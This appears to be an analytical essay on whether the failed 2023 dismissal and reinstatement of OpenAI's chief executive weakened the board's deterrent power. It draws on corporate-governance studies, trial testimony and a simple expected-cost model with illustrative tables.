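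When the danger rose from the lower to the upper quartile, the connected companies increased their borrowing by 0.8 per cent and their payouts to shareholders by 0.4 per cent relative to the others. They cut capital spending by 0.4 per cent and cash holdings by 0.6 per cent. Over two years, these changes were 35 to 80 per cent as large as those at the real targets. Return on assets improved by about 0.6 per cent, and their valuations rose by roughly 2.4 per cent more than those of unconnected companies. Companies that made the changes were then less likely to become targets.

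Gantchev and colleagues also found that the changes occurred at companies that had reason to respond to the threat. For example, payouts increased only at companies that had been paying out less than their industry's median, and companies whose shares were hard to trade, which activists tend to avoid, did not respond significantly. Companies that activists actually targeted cut their chief executives' pay, but threatened companies left it unchanged.

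Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring deterrence. Companies in the same industry had about the same legal exposure to activists, but those whose directors knew people who had been through a campaign reacted more strongly. This fits the idea that a threat works through a leader's own estimate of the danger. It also fits Myerson's advice that the conditions for punishment should be predictable, because activists' complaints were familiar enough for companies to fix the problems in advance. The design assumes that well-connected boards don't differ in some other way that matters only when activist money pours in. Gantchev and colleagues tested several such explanations, including mergers and competition from improved rivals, and did not find that they accounted for the results.

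### What entrenchment costs when the leader behaves

Lyman's working paper models a chief executive who can secretly divert the company's money to himself. The board can discourage this with pay that depends on results and with the threat of firing. Entrenchment makes firing harder for the directors, so the threat weakens and they rely more on pay. Lyman estimates that without entrenchment average pay would be 9.1 per cent lower. The effect is worth about $907,000 a year to the best fifth of chief executives and $45,000 to the worst fifth.

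In the model, the board always writes a contract under which the chief executive diverts nothing, so weakening the threat of removal changes only how much the company has to pay him to behave this way. An outsider looking only at conduct could not tell a leader who faces a strong threat of removal from one who faces a weak threat, which is another reason why a clean record is poor evidence about a board's power. The 9.1 per cent is an estimate from a model of pay, though, and Lyman did not observe any company that lost its entrenchment.

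He also finds that boards in his model learn so slowly that about 40 per cent of their initial uncertainty about a chief executive's quality remains after fifteen years. Independent directors make replacing the chief executive only a little easier, since the effective cost of doing so is about 15 per cent higher at companies with the least independent boards than at those with the most.

### After a challenge that fails

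Altman survived an attempt to remove him, and these studies were not designed to follow leaders who survive. The closest parallels would be a failed coup and a lost proxy fight, in which a challenger forces a contested vote for board seats and loses. A leader who survives might become more careful because he has learned that people will try to remove him, or more secure because he has seen them fail, especially if he can purge those who tried.

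Some indirect evidence suggests that, on average, a public challenge seems to leave a leader with less room for error. Jenter and Lewellen found that departures caused by bad results rose around corporate misconduct, activist campaigns and sales by large institutional investors, while other departures did not. Around these events, smaller falls in performance were enough to end a chief executive's tenure. But the average combines leaders whose challengers won with leaders whose challengers gave up. The study by Gantchev and colleagues has the same limitation, because it includes companies as targets however the campaign ended.

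Studying only leaders who survived a challenge would create a new problem, because challenges are more likely to fail against leaders who were already strong. If these leaders later acted as though they could not be removed, the failed challenge might have given them that confidence, or they might have been secure all along. The challengers' position afterwards also matters. An activist shareholder who loses a vote still owns the shares and can try again the next year, whereas three of the four directors who dismissed Altman gave up their seats.

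### What carries over to AI developers

The studies give some reason to think that leaders respond to the threat of dismissal, most strongly when they see people like themselves dismissed and know what would trigger their own dismissal. This response doesn't depend on selling shares or running factories, so it should also apply to the head of an AI company who sees another AI company's board dismiss its leader.

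Companies under pressure from activist investors changed their borrowing, payouts and cash holdings, which any investor can read in the accounts, but left the chief executive's pay as it was. Directors who care about candour or safety have a harder task, because a withheld test result does not appear in a share price. A leader who feared them might likewise put his effort into whatever they could easily check, such as published safety policies.

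A mission-driven board also exists for purposes other than improving performance for shareholders. Managers who no longer feared a takeover paid their workers more and closed fewer plants, which investors see as slack management but workers may see as decent treatment. A nonprofit board might want its chief executive to delay a profitable product, but the takeover and activist studies measure a threat that pushes executives the other way. Competition does not solve this problem, because where Giroud and Mueller found that it kept managers efficient, it did so by penalising high costs, which would include the cost of careful testing.

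Lyman's directors can make up for a weak threat of dismissal by tying pay to results. Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI, so he had no shares of his own there that would lose value if he misbehaved.

The companies in these studies differ from OpenAI most in how much they depended on their staff staying. Bertrand and Mullainathan studied manufacturers, whose plants would still be there if the managers left, and a buyer in the 1980s could sell those plants to pay for the takeover. Taylor's boards behaved as if a firing would cost shareholders some hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because the directors found it unpleasant. OpenAI's directors risked losing nearly all the staff to a partner that already supplied the company's computing power. Few of the companies studied could have lost their whole business to another employer within a week, so the studies provide little evidence of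 how often the board of a company that could would be able to dismiss a leader without having to reverse the decision.

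## Did the threat of removal shape Altman's conduct before he was fired?

The reversal of Altman's firing could have weakened the threat of removal at OpenAI only if that threat constrained him before he was fired. He knew the directors could fire him and said so publicly. But several former directors and executives have said that he withheld important facts from the board or misled colleagues, which he denies. If they are broadly right, the threat did not make him candid with the directors, although it may have affected other things he did.

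### What Altman said about being removable

On 22 June 2023, five months before the dismissal, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Altman on stage in San Francisco why people should trust him with so much power. He replied that they shouldn't. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he said, as quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. Analytics India Magazine also quoted him as saying that the board should become more democratic over time, until it included all of humanity. Two days after the dismissal, Fortune wrote that he had frequently pointed out the board's power to fire him.

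These remarks show that he knew the rule, but not how likely he thought the directors were to use it. Even if he thought they never would, he had a reason to mention it. He had been travelling the world to talk to lawmakers about AI, and a chief executive is easier to trust if others can dismiss him.

Altman's lack of shares is evidence that he took the board's independence seriously, because he gave something up for it. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, wrote that he had initially chosen to hold no stake so that most of the board would remain independent of the company. He still had something to lose, since he told a conference that the job gave him impact, access to interesting conversations and an interesting life. So if the threat of removal failed to constrain him, it was probably not because he had little to lose.

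### What the directors say he kept from them

In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast called The TED AI Show that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Her best-known example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. She said the directors learned of it on Twitter.

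She also said on the podcast that Altman had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has described his ownership as temporary. She added that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

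The ChatGPT claim has the most support. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). She works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Musk was suing OpenAI, so she was not a neutral witness. But her account matches Toner's. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to report. That might excuse the omission, but it doesn't contradict the directors' account.

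Toner's claim about the weeks before the dismissal is harder to judge. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever, who voted with her to dismiss Altman in November, later testified that he had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported asking her to leave. So Altman's wish to replace her was not suspicious in itself, and Toner's accusation depends on whether he deceived other directors.

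### The evidence under oath

Musk's lawsuit produced more evidence, most of it given under oath. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had donated money, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. No court ruled on whether Altman had misled his directors. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge said she would accept its verdict, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. Even a verdict for Musk might not have settled whether Altman misled the directors, because Musk's claims were about the use of charitable assets.

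In video testimony, Toner said the way she learned of ChatGPT had not surprised her because she was used to the board not being informed about things. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley, also on video, said the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

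In 2023 Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for it, and that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

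OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel separate from the board of directors, reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the panel.

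Altman rejected these descriptions. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also called himself honest and trustworthy, Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

Four people who complain of the same habit are more persuasive than one, but these witnesses are less independent than they look because they partly relied on the same evidence. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he did not speak to several of the people it named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". On the safety review, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel or whether Altman had opposed it. Murati now runs a competitor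 of OpenAI, though she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that her documents mostly confused her own story.

If their account is broadly right, the threat of dismissal may have failed because Altman did not expect the directors to act, or because they rarely learned what he was doing. It may also have restrained him in ways that left no record.

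### Did he expect the directors to act?

For most of his time as chief executive, Altman had good reason to think that the directors would not dismiss him. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it, because it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly to Altman. The vote count is consistent with this. When the board had nine members, a majority was five, and Sutskever and the three outsiders had only four votes. After two of the three directors who left in 2023 had gone, four votes were a majority of the remaining seven. So a, the chance that directors who knew of a breach would try to remove him, probably rose sharply within a few months.

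Altman seems not to have noticed the threat. He said in January 2024 that the dismissal had left him "super caught off-guard", as Pringle (2024) reported in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*. The four directors had kept their discussions from him, so he could not respond to the danger. To deter him in autumn 2023, they would have had to tell him that his job was at risk, but Sutskever believed that Altman would defeat them if he knew. Secrecy therefore helped the board on the removal criterion in the short run but hurt it on the deterrence criterion.

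In any warning, the board would also have had to tell Altman what would get him dismissed. Toner testified that the board dismissed him for "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Directors may reasonably dismiss a leader for a pattern, but each omission can then look harmless to the leader. Myerson's advice to make the conditions for punishment predictable is meant to prevent this problem.

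The ChatGPT launch also suggests that Altman did not expect dismissal. Nobody can hide a public launch, so d, the chance that the board would learn of it, was practically 1. In the baseline model, a leader loses 82 on average when the board tries to remove him, so he would stay silent to gain 2 only if he put a below 2 / 82, or about 2.4 per cent. Altman probably gained much less than 2 from silence, since telling the directors would have taken one email, and even a tiny fear of dismissal should have made him send it. Either he thought there was almost no chance that they would dismiss him over the launch, or it did not occur to him that they would object.

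There is also some evidence that Altman worried about losing power. In 2026 The New Yorker described notes by Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher and later a founder of Anthropic, in passages that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. According to the notes, Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup, and the executive denied saying so. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". If that account and Toner's account of his campaign against her are accurate, the prospect of losing power may have affected his conduct without making him more candid. A leader who fears his directors can tell them more, or he can try to change the board's membership. The latter lowers a, and a board that watches only for good behaviour may miss it.

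### Did the directors find out?

The directors' other complaints concern things the public could not see. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. The New Yorker reported that Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. McCauley learned of it only because an employee took her aside as she was leaving the meeting.

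A director who relies on chance meetings with employees will miss a lot, and the outside directors had few such meetings. Sutskever said he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met, and that he had not dealt with Toner much in 2023 before they discussed Altman. When the outside directors did learn of something, they still had to decide whether it was a breach. Toner said that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation, and that the four directors took years to conclude that they could not believe him.

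In 2023 executives began to tell the outsiders what they knew. Toner said the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her. Sutskever had been on the board with her since 2021, and he had serious complaints about Altman well before the outsiders heard them, but he was waiting for a majority that might act on them. This is a reason to treat the two explanations as connected. A director who thinks the board will never act has little reason to bring it evidence, so d stayed low while a was close to zero.

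### Restraint, and who imposed it

Altman followed some rules that constrained him. While Zilis was a director, OpenAI considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Wang reported that both men disclosed the interest and did not vote. Zilis still thought the deal strange. The directors also voted on the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. Altman respected the board's formal authority in both cases. But charities commonly require people with a conflict of interest to disclose it and abstain, and Microsoft was unlikely to sign such a contract without the board's approval, so he might have done the same even if he had no reason to fear the directors.

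OpenAI also held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019, and it spent about half a year testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It presented both delays as company policy, so it is unclear whether fear of the directors played any part. In the safety review that Murati described, the restraint came from her and from an internal rule. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same model, without a review, which conflicts with her testimony that the model went through the panel. In neither account was Altman the one who insisted on a review.

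The threat of removal may have restrained Altman in ways that were never recorded, because the directors could not testify about a plan he dropped before it reached them. Altman and the executives who prepared board meetings with him could have described such a plan, but they had little reason to.

Altman does appear to have responded to the threat of staff quitting. The New Yorker reported that in OpenAI's early years its executives discussed a plan to make national governments compete to fund the company, and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious about the idea. Page Hedley, an adviser at OpenAI at the time, said Altman always cared more about losing staff than about the danger that the plan might cause a war between great powers. In November 2023 most of the staff threatened to quit, this time to get him reinstated.

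## Why might the reversal have weakened or strengthened the threat at OpenAI?

Everyone connected with OpenAI saw the staff's threat to quit succeed. The reversal gave Altman reason to revise his estimates of all three chances in the model of the leader's choice: that the directors learn of a breach (d), that they then try to remove him (a) and that the removal lasts (s). It also changed what staff, investors and later directors thought they could do, which affects those estimates.

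### What Altman learned

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Altman says he accepted his dismissal on the Friday it happened and began thinking about running a small research effort. He says it did not occur to him that anyone might undo the board's decision, but that evening OpenAI's executives told him they would fight it. He sounds less resigned in The New Yorker's account, quoted by thezvi, which says he flew home that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". If Altman's version is right, he thought the dismissal was likely to last when the directors fired him, and learned within days that it was not.

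Fridman also asked whether Altman trusted himself with the power that would come from building artificial general intelligence first. Altman answered that no one person should have total control over OpenAI. He conceded that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". He said it was now harder to claim that the board could just fire him. Nine months earlier he had told the journalist Emily Chang that it could. The later remark deserves more weight, because a chief executive who wants the public's trust gains little by admitting that his board couldn't remove him. But Altman was describing one event and did not predict how another attempt would end.

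Altman also learned how much an attempt to remove him hurts, even when it fails. He called it the most painful professional experience of his life and said he spent the next month or so in a "fugue state". That suggests a high K, the loss a leader suffers from a failed attempt. But he also found out that losing the job for good might hurt less than he had feared, because within three days Microsoft was ready to hire him and his colleagues. He testified in 2026 that he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" there (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). A smaller L, the loss from a removal that lasts, weakens the threat even if dismissals hold. In the baseline case, with s still at 0.8, the threat stops deterring him once L falls from 100 to below 47.5.

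Altman told Fridman that the shock had made him less trusting and more inclined to plan for bad scenarios. A warier leader might keep his directors better informed to avoid another surprise. He might also take more care over who the directors are. Altman recalled that when three board seats became vacant in 2023, "we couldn't agree on who to add". Those vacancies let four people remove him.

A remark Altman reportedly made in the week of his dismissal casts doubt on whether any threat would have changed his behaviour. According to The New Yorker, when the directors pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it. If he meant it, the problem was his character, which threats do little to change.

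### What the staff and Microsoft learned

Before November 2023, employees could not know how many of their colleagues would side with a dismissed chief executive. Afterwards they knew that nearly everyone would at least sign a letter, and that a letter could be enough to reverse a dismissal. The letter was a successful threat in Schelling's sense, because the signatories never had to carry it out. A second letter would be easier to organise, since each employee would expect the others to sign.

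The crisis may also have affected who wants to work at OpenAI. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, pointed out that the directors had conceded that destroying the company might be "consistent with the mission". They expected talented people to prefer an employer with guaranteed jobs. If they are right, a board that seems ready to act will gradually lose the employees most likely to tolerate such action, and s will fall further.

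Employees can also use their leverage against OpenAI's executives, and had earlier done so to make them drop a plan. A leader who lost the staff's support would be easier to remove than Altman was, and directors who could explain their decision to the staff might win some of that support. The directors' silence and the pending share sale both hurt the old board, but neither would necessarily recur.

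Fortune reported that on the Monday after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, said "Surprises are bad" and told Bloomberg that Microsoft would push for changes to the board's structure. He had learned that OpenAI could dismiss its leader without asking him, but also that he could influence the outcome without a vote, by offering jobs. Nadella testified in 2026 that he made the offer to prevent OpenAI's collapse. Even if he did not want to defeat the directors, his offer made it much easier for the staff to do so.

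An investor's response to such a lesson could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A partner that hears of a planned dismissal early might help the board keep the company running, which would raise *s*. It might also warn the chief executive, which would make directors more reluctant to attempt one and so lower *a*.

### What later directors learned

Anyone who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis knew that three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during those days with what she regarded as an intimidation tactic. A director who wanted to keep the seat, or to avoid such pressure, would think hard before trying to dismiss him again.

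A director who cared only about the mission had a better reason for caution, because even a dismissal that lasted could make matters worse. Lostri and colleagues observed that the dismissal nearly moved Altman from a company with some checks on his ambitions to Microsoft, where he would have been free to build and release models as fast as possible. The directors would have kept control of OpenAI, but the people they were supposed to oversee would have been working elsewhere.

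The former directors disagree about whether removing Altman was worth it. Sutskever said within three days that he deeply regretted his part. In November 2026, Toner told Nilay Patel on The Verge's podcast Decoder that she would of course vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). That could encourage a future director, but Toner had already lost her seat when she said it, and she now runs the Georgetown research centre where she worked at the time, so her career did not depend on OpenAI.

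WilmerHale's review probably also affected later directors' willingness to act. It suggests that directors who dismiss a chief executive over lost trust are on safe legal ground. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, but a chief executive could still read the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" as a sign that the new board would tolerate similar conduct. The published summary did little to correct that reading because it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, as Fortune (2024) noted. Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not shared the report itself inside or outside the company, according to the AI news site The Decoder. If leaders and staff don't know why the board lost trust in Altman, they can't tell what conduct would make a board lose trust again.

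The new board could learn from the old board's mistakes. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that announcing Altman's removal late on a Friday was clumsy and that leaving the chair out of such a decision was unheard of. Including the chair would have been hard in this case, because the chair was Brockman, who resigned in support of Altman the same day. Other lessons are easier to apply. Directors can keep a written record of specific breaches to show staff, agree on a replacement CEO who wants the job, and find out which executives and investors would support them.

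Preparation of this kind increases the risk of leaks, which the old directors feared. A board can avoid part of this problem by preparing before it has any dispute with the chief executive. For instance, it can keep a standing plan for an emergency successor, which doesn't imply that anyone has done something wrong.

Altman told Fridman that the new directors had more board experience, and that OpenAI now looked for groups of directors who together knew about nonprofits, law, governance and running companies. These directors are more likely to know how to carry out a dismissal, but they may also bring the habits of ordinary boards, which rarely dismiss anyone.

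### Did the old board lose, or change its mind?

At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo played jurors the clip in which Altman said that his dismissal had not quite worked in practice. Altman later told OpenAI's lawyer under questioning that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board. On this account, the board never lost its power, because it made all three decisions.

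Altman is right about the formal authority, and some of what happened that weekend supports him. He told Fridman that two directors phoned him on Saturday morning to ask about his return, two days before the staff's letter and Microsoft's job offer. On Sunday the directors turned down his terms and appointed Emmett Shear instead. Even at the end they got some of what they wanted. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman said the old directors had suggested Summers, though he had thought of Taylor before that weekend.

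But Altman also told Fridman that he needed new board members to return. Molo pressed him in court on his conditions, which included getting rid of the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. The directors appointed their successors, but they agreed to leave because most of the staff had threatened to go. They had authority over some of the terms, but much less over whether Altman came back.

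If the directors did change their minds freely, that would weaken one argument against the board. The reversal would then be weak evidence of what happens to directors who hold firm, and a more determined board might make a dismissal last. But it would do less to restore deterrence. A leader who expects the directors to dismiss him and then ask him back the next morning has no more reason to fear them than one who expects the staff to overrule them, so both would put s low.

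### The model with new estimates

The table below puts new estimates into the formula for the expected cost of a breach. As in the baseline case, the gain G is 2 and L is 100, so the threat deters when the expected cost exceeds 2. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured Altman's estimates.

| What the leader believes | d | a | s | K | Expected cost | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
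| Baseline, before the reversal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.1 | Yes |
| A dismissal would probably not last | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | No |
| The same, and the directors have become timid | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.29 | No |
| It would not last, but the directors are better informed and readier to act | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.99 | Yes |
| It would not last, but even a failed attempt would hurt badly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 2.3 | Yes |
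| The directors have prepared, so a dismissal has a fair chance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.3 | Yes |

When s falls to 0.1, the average loss from an attempt drops from 82 to 19, and the threat weakens by more than three quarters. If the directors also become less willing to act, it shrinks to almost nothing. But if they learn of seven breaches in ten instead of five, and act on three in ten of those instead of one, the expected loss returns almost to its original level, even though nine out of ten attempts would still fail.

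With s at 0.1, the threat deters only if d × a, the chance that a breach leads to an attempt, is above 2 / 19, or about 0.105. That is more than double the baseline of 0.05. Better information alone can't raise it enough, because even if the directors learned of every breach, an unchanged a of 0.1 would give an expected cost of 1.9, just short of the gain of 2.

The last two rows of the table show two ways to deter the leader. He is deterred if a failed attempt to remove him would hurt him more than a third as much as losing the job, even if nothing else improves. Directors can also deter him by preparing well enough to raise s, their chance of removing him, above one third, which is still less than even.

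### What each side has to defend

The argument that the reversal weakened the threat assumes that leaders at OpenAI now expect a dismissal to fail, and that they do not expect the directors to be much better informed or readier to act. Altman's remark to Fridman supports the first assumption, but one case doesn't by itself justify lowering s from 0.8 to 0.1. Suppose his earlier estimate had the weight of five similar cases, with the dismissal lasting in four. One more case, a failure, would lower s only to four in six, and the expected cost of a breach only to 3.5. The larger fall makes sense if November 2023 revealed something permanent about OpenAI, such as a staff that will follow its chief executive and a rich partner willing to hire them all. The letter, which nearly all of the staff signed, is good evidence for this, but the case weakens as employees leave, partners change or the chief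 executive loses support.

There is less evidence that the directors became timid. People can reasonably be expected to notice what happened to their predecessors, but the public record of the crisis doesn't show what Taylor, Summers or later directors concluded from it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) wrote in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that Altman had consolidated his power over the following year. That could mean directors feared him or agreed with him.

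The view that the reversal strengthened the threat is harder to defend. A leader must think that the present directors are likely to act, and most of the directors who showed that a board would do so have left. Altman helped choose their first replacements. D'Angelo is the exception, and Altman knows that he voted for the removal. Altman may also doubt the loyalty of any director now, since Sutskever supplied the deciding vote despite being a co-founder and an executive.

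The case is better for d. Altman now knows that his executives may save screenshots and take them to the board, as Murati and Sutskever did. After the attempt to remove him, he spent months without a board seat and under investigation, and in 2026 he had to defend his honesty in court against former directors and colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) remarked that the criticisms were not new. If he wants to avoid another such episode, he has reason to be more careful. Studies of ordinary companies suggest that chief executives have less room for error after a public challenge, although those studies don't look separately at leaders who kept their jobs. But Altman could also conclude that public accusations are bearable, because he kept his job through all of them.

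Myerson's point that a threat deters only as far as good behaviour reduces the risk also counts against the strengthening case. In the row with better-informed and readier directors, a breach leads to an attempt 21 per cent of the time. If the leader thinks there is an 11 per cent chance of an attempt even when he does nothing wrong, a breach adds only ten points to his risk. Avoiding that extra risk is worth 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 to him, less than the 2 he gains from the breach. If Altman was as confused by his dismissal as he said, he may have learned to fear directors without learning what to do differently.

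The belief that dismissals won't last therefore has better support than the belief that the directors became much readier to act. If deterrence survived at OpenAI, it was probably because Altman didn't want to go through the experience again, or because later directors had prepared well enough to give a dismissal a fair chance.

### What Toner and McCauley concluded

In a 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley argued from their experience at OpenAI that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Lostri and colleagues had gone further a week after the crisis, calling meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms a chimera.

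The two former directors know more than outsiders about how the board worked, but they also lost the dispute, and their evidence comes from one company. Profit probably contributed to the reversal, but so did the staff's doubts about the directors' competence, and a board that had explained its decision might have kept more support. A board that can't reliably constrain executives when the most money is at stake may still have made them more careful on ordinary days, so the former directors' conclusion is much stronger about removal than about deterrence.

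Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-wrote the chimera article, was more cautious in 2024. He and Brett McDonnell wrote that the episode had shown the promise and limits of OpenAI's structure, and that the structure could still have merit. They suggested that regulators might appoint one or a few directors to the boards of AI companies. These directors would not owe their seats to the chief executive, and staff could not easily force a government to withdraw them. But a minority of directors could not dismiss anyone without persuading others.

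Toner has since called for checks from outside the boardroom. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, published as *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that hardly anyone controls AI companies and called for them to disclose more and admit independent auditors. In 2026, Infobae reported, she told The Verge that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, and that she therefore wants different structures and more people involved. Auditors would mainly raise d by helping OpenAI's directors hear about breaches without relying on chance conversations with employees, but the directors would still have to be willing to act on them.

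## How could a change in deterrence be observed?

If the reversal strengthened the threat of removal at OpenAI, its leaders should now be telling the directors more, and sooner, than they did before November 2023. If it weakened the threat, they should be putting less effort into keeping the directors informed and satisfied. Both claims are about a change, so evidence about the present board means little without evidence about the old one. Accounts of the ChatGPT launch suggest that Altman did not fear the old board much, so a fall in deterrence might be too small to notice, while a rise would be easier to detect.

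### Signs to look for

| Sign | If the threat grew stronger | If the threat grew weaker | Main rival explanation | Can outsiders see it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors hear of launches and incidents before the public does | Nearly always, with time to object | Often late, or from the news | Written rules now require briefings | Rarely, and usually years later |
| A board committee delays a release, or sets conditions, against management's wishes | Now and then, and management complies | Almost never, or management finds a way round | A serious incident would make any committee act | Only if someone involved discloses it |
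| Directors leave after disagreements | Seldom, because leaders settle disputes with them | More often, if directors know enough to disagree | Other jobs, conflicts of interest, ordinary turnover | The departure, but seldom the reason |
| Leaders seek stronger voting rights | More, because they fear removal | Less, because they already feel safe | Protection against investors before a stock listing | Yes, once a company files to list |
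| Disputes about leaders' candour with directors surface in court or the press | Fewer about recent events | More about recent events | Lawsuits and leaks bring out old quarrels | Yes, but late and selectively |

The most direct sign is whether directors hear of things before the public does, because that is what Toner and Zilis complained about. Since 2024 OpenAI has had a Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who can halt a model's release. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leadership briefs this committee on safety evaluations for major releases. A briefing that a rule requires is weak evidence that leaders fear the board. Stronger evidence would be leaders volunteering things that no rule covers, such as a minor launch or a near miss in testing, or giving directors weeks rather than a night to read the papers.

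A delayed release is evidence of deterrence only if the committee and management disagreed about it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses the risks and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can still stop a model that meets the company's thresholds, but most delays will begin with management. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited its own researchers' concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Management might have done this even without a board, or it might have done it because it expected the committee to refuse. An outsider would need drafts and messages from the preceding weeks to know which.

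Outsiders can easily see that a director has left, but it is hard for them to tell what the departure means. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose that a director resigned over a disagreement about its operations or policies, but a private company has no such duty. If a director complained in a resignation letter that leaders had withheld information, that would favour the view that the threat of removal had weakened. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a departure "to pursue other interests".

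Leaders' efforts to get more votes are hard to interpret as evidence of deterrence. A chief executive who felt safe would have little reason to bargain for extra votes, but once he has them he has less to fear. He may also be worried about someone other than the board. Anthropic's seven founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Its prospectus warned that this could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. But most of the directors answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and the founders' votes do not give them control over those seats. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces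 the structure to other companies' arrangements, including that of The New York Times. The founders may plausibly have wanted protection against investors.

Disputes about candour take years to come out. Toner's account of the 2022 ChatGPT launch came out in 2024, and Zilis's in 2026. Few disputes about 2025 or 2026 would be public yet, even if leaders were regularly misleading the board. Criticism from staff is more common, but it is usually about something else. Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'* reported that David Robinson, a former safety employee, wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI and other companies are not careful enough. His complaint was about OpenAI's culture, and doesn't settle whether its chief executive was honest with the directors.

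### Why quiet years prove little

The main mistake is to treat the absence of conflict as evidence, because relations can be quiet whether leaders fear the board or ignore it. The problem can be stated precisely with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. An observer multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio to get her updated odds. Suppose she initially thinks strong and weak deterrence are equally likely at some company, so her odds are 1 to 1. The percentages in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

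| What she observes | Probability if deterrence is strong | Probability if deterrence is weak | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability that deterrence is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year without a clash | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
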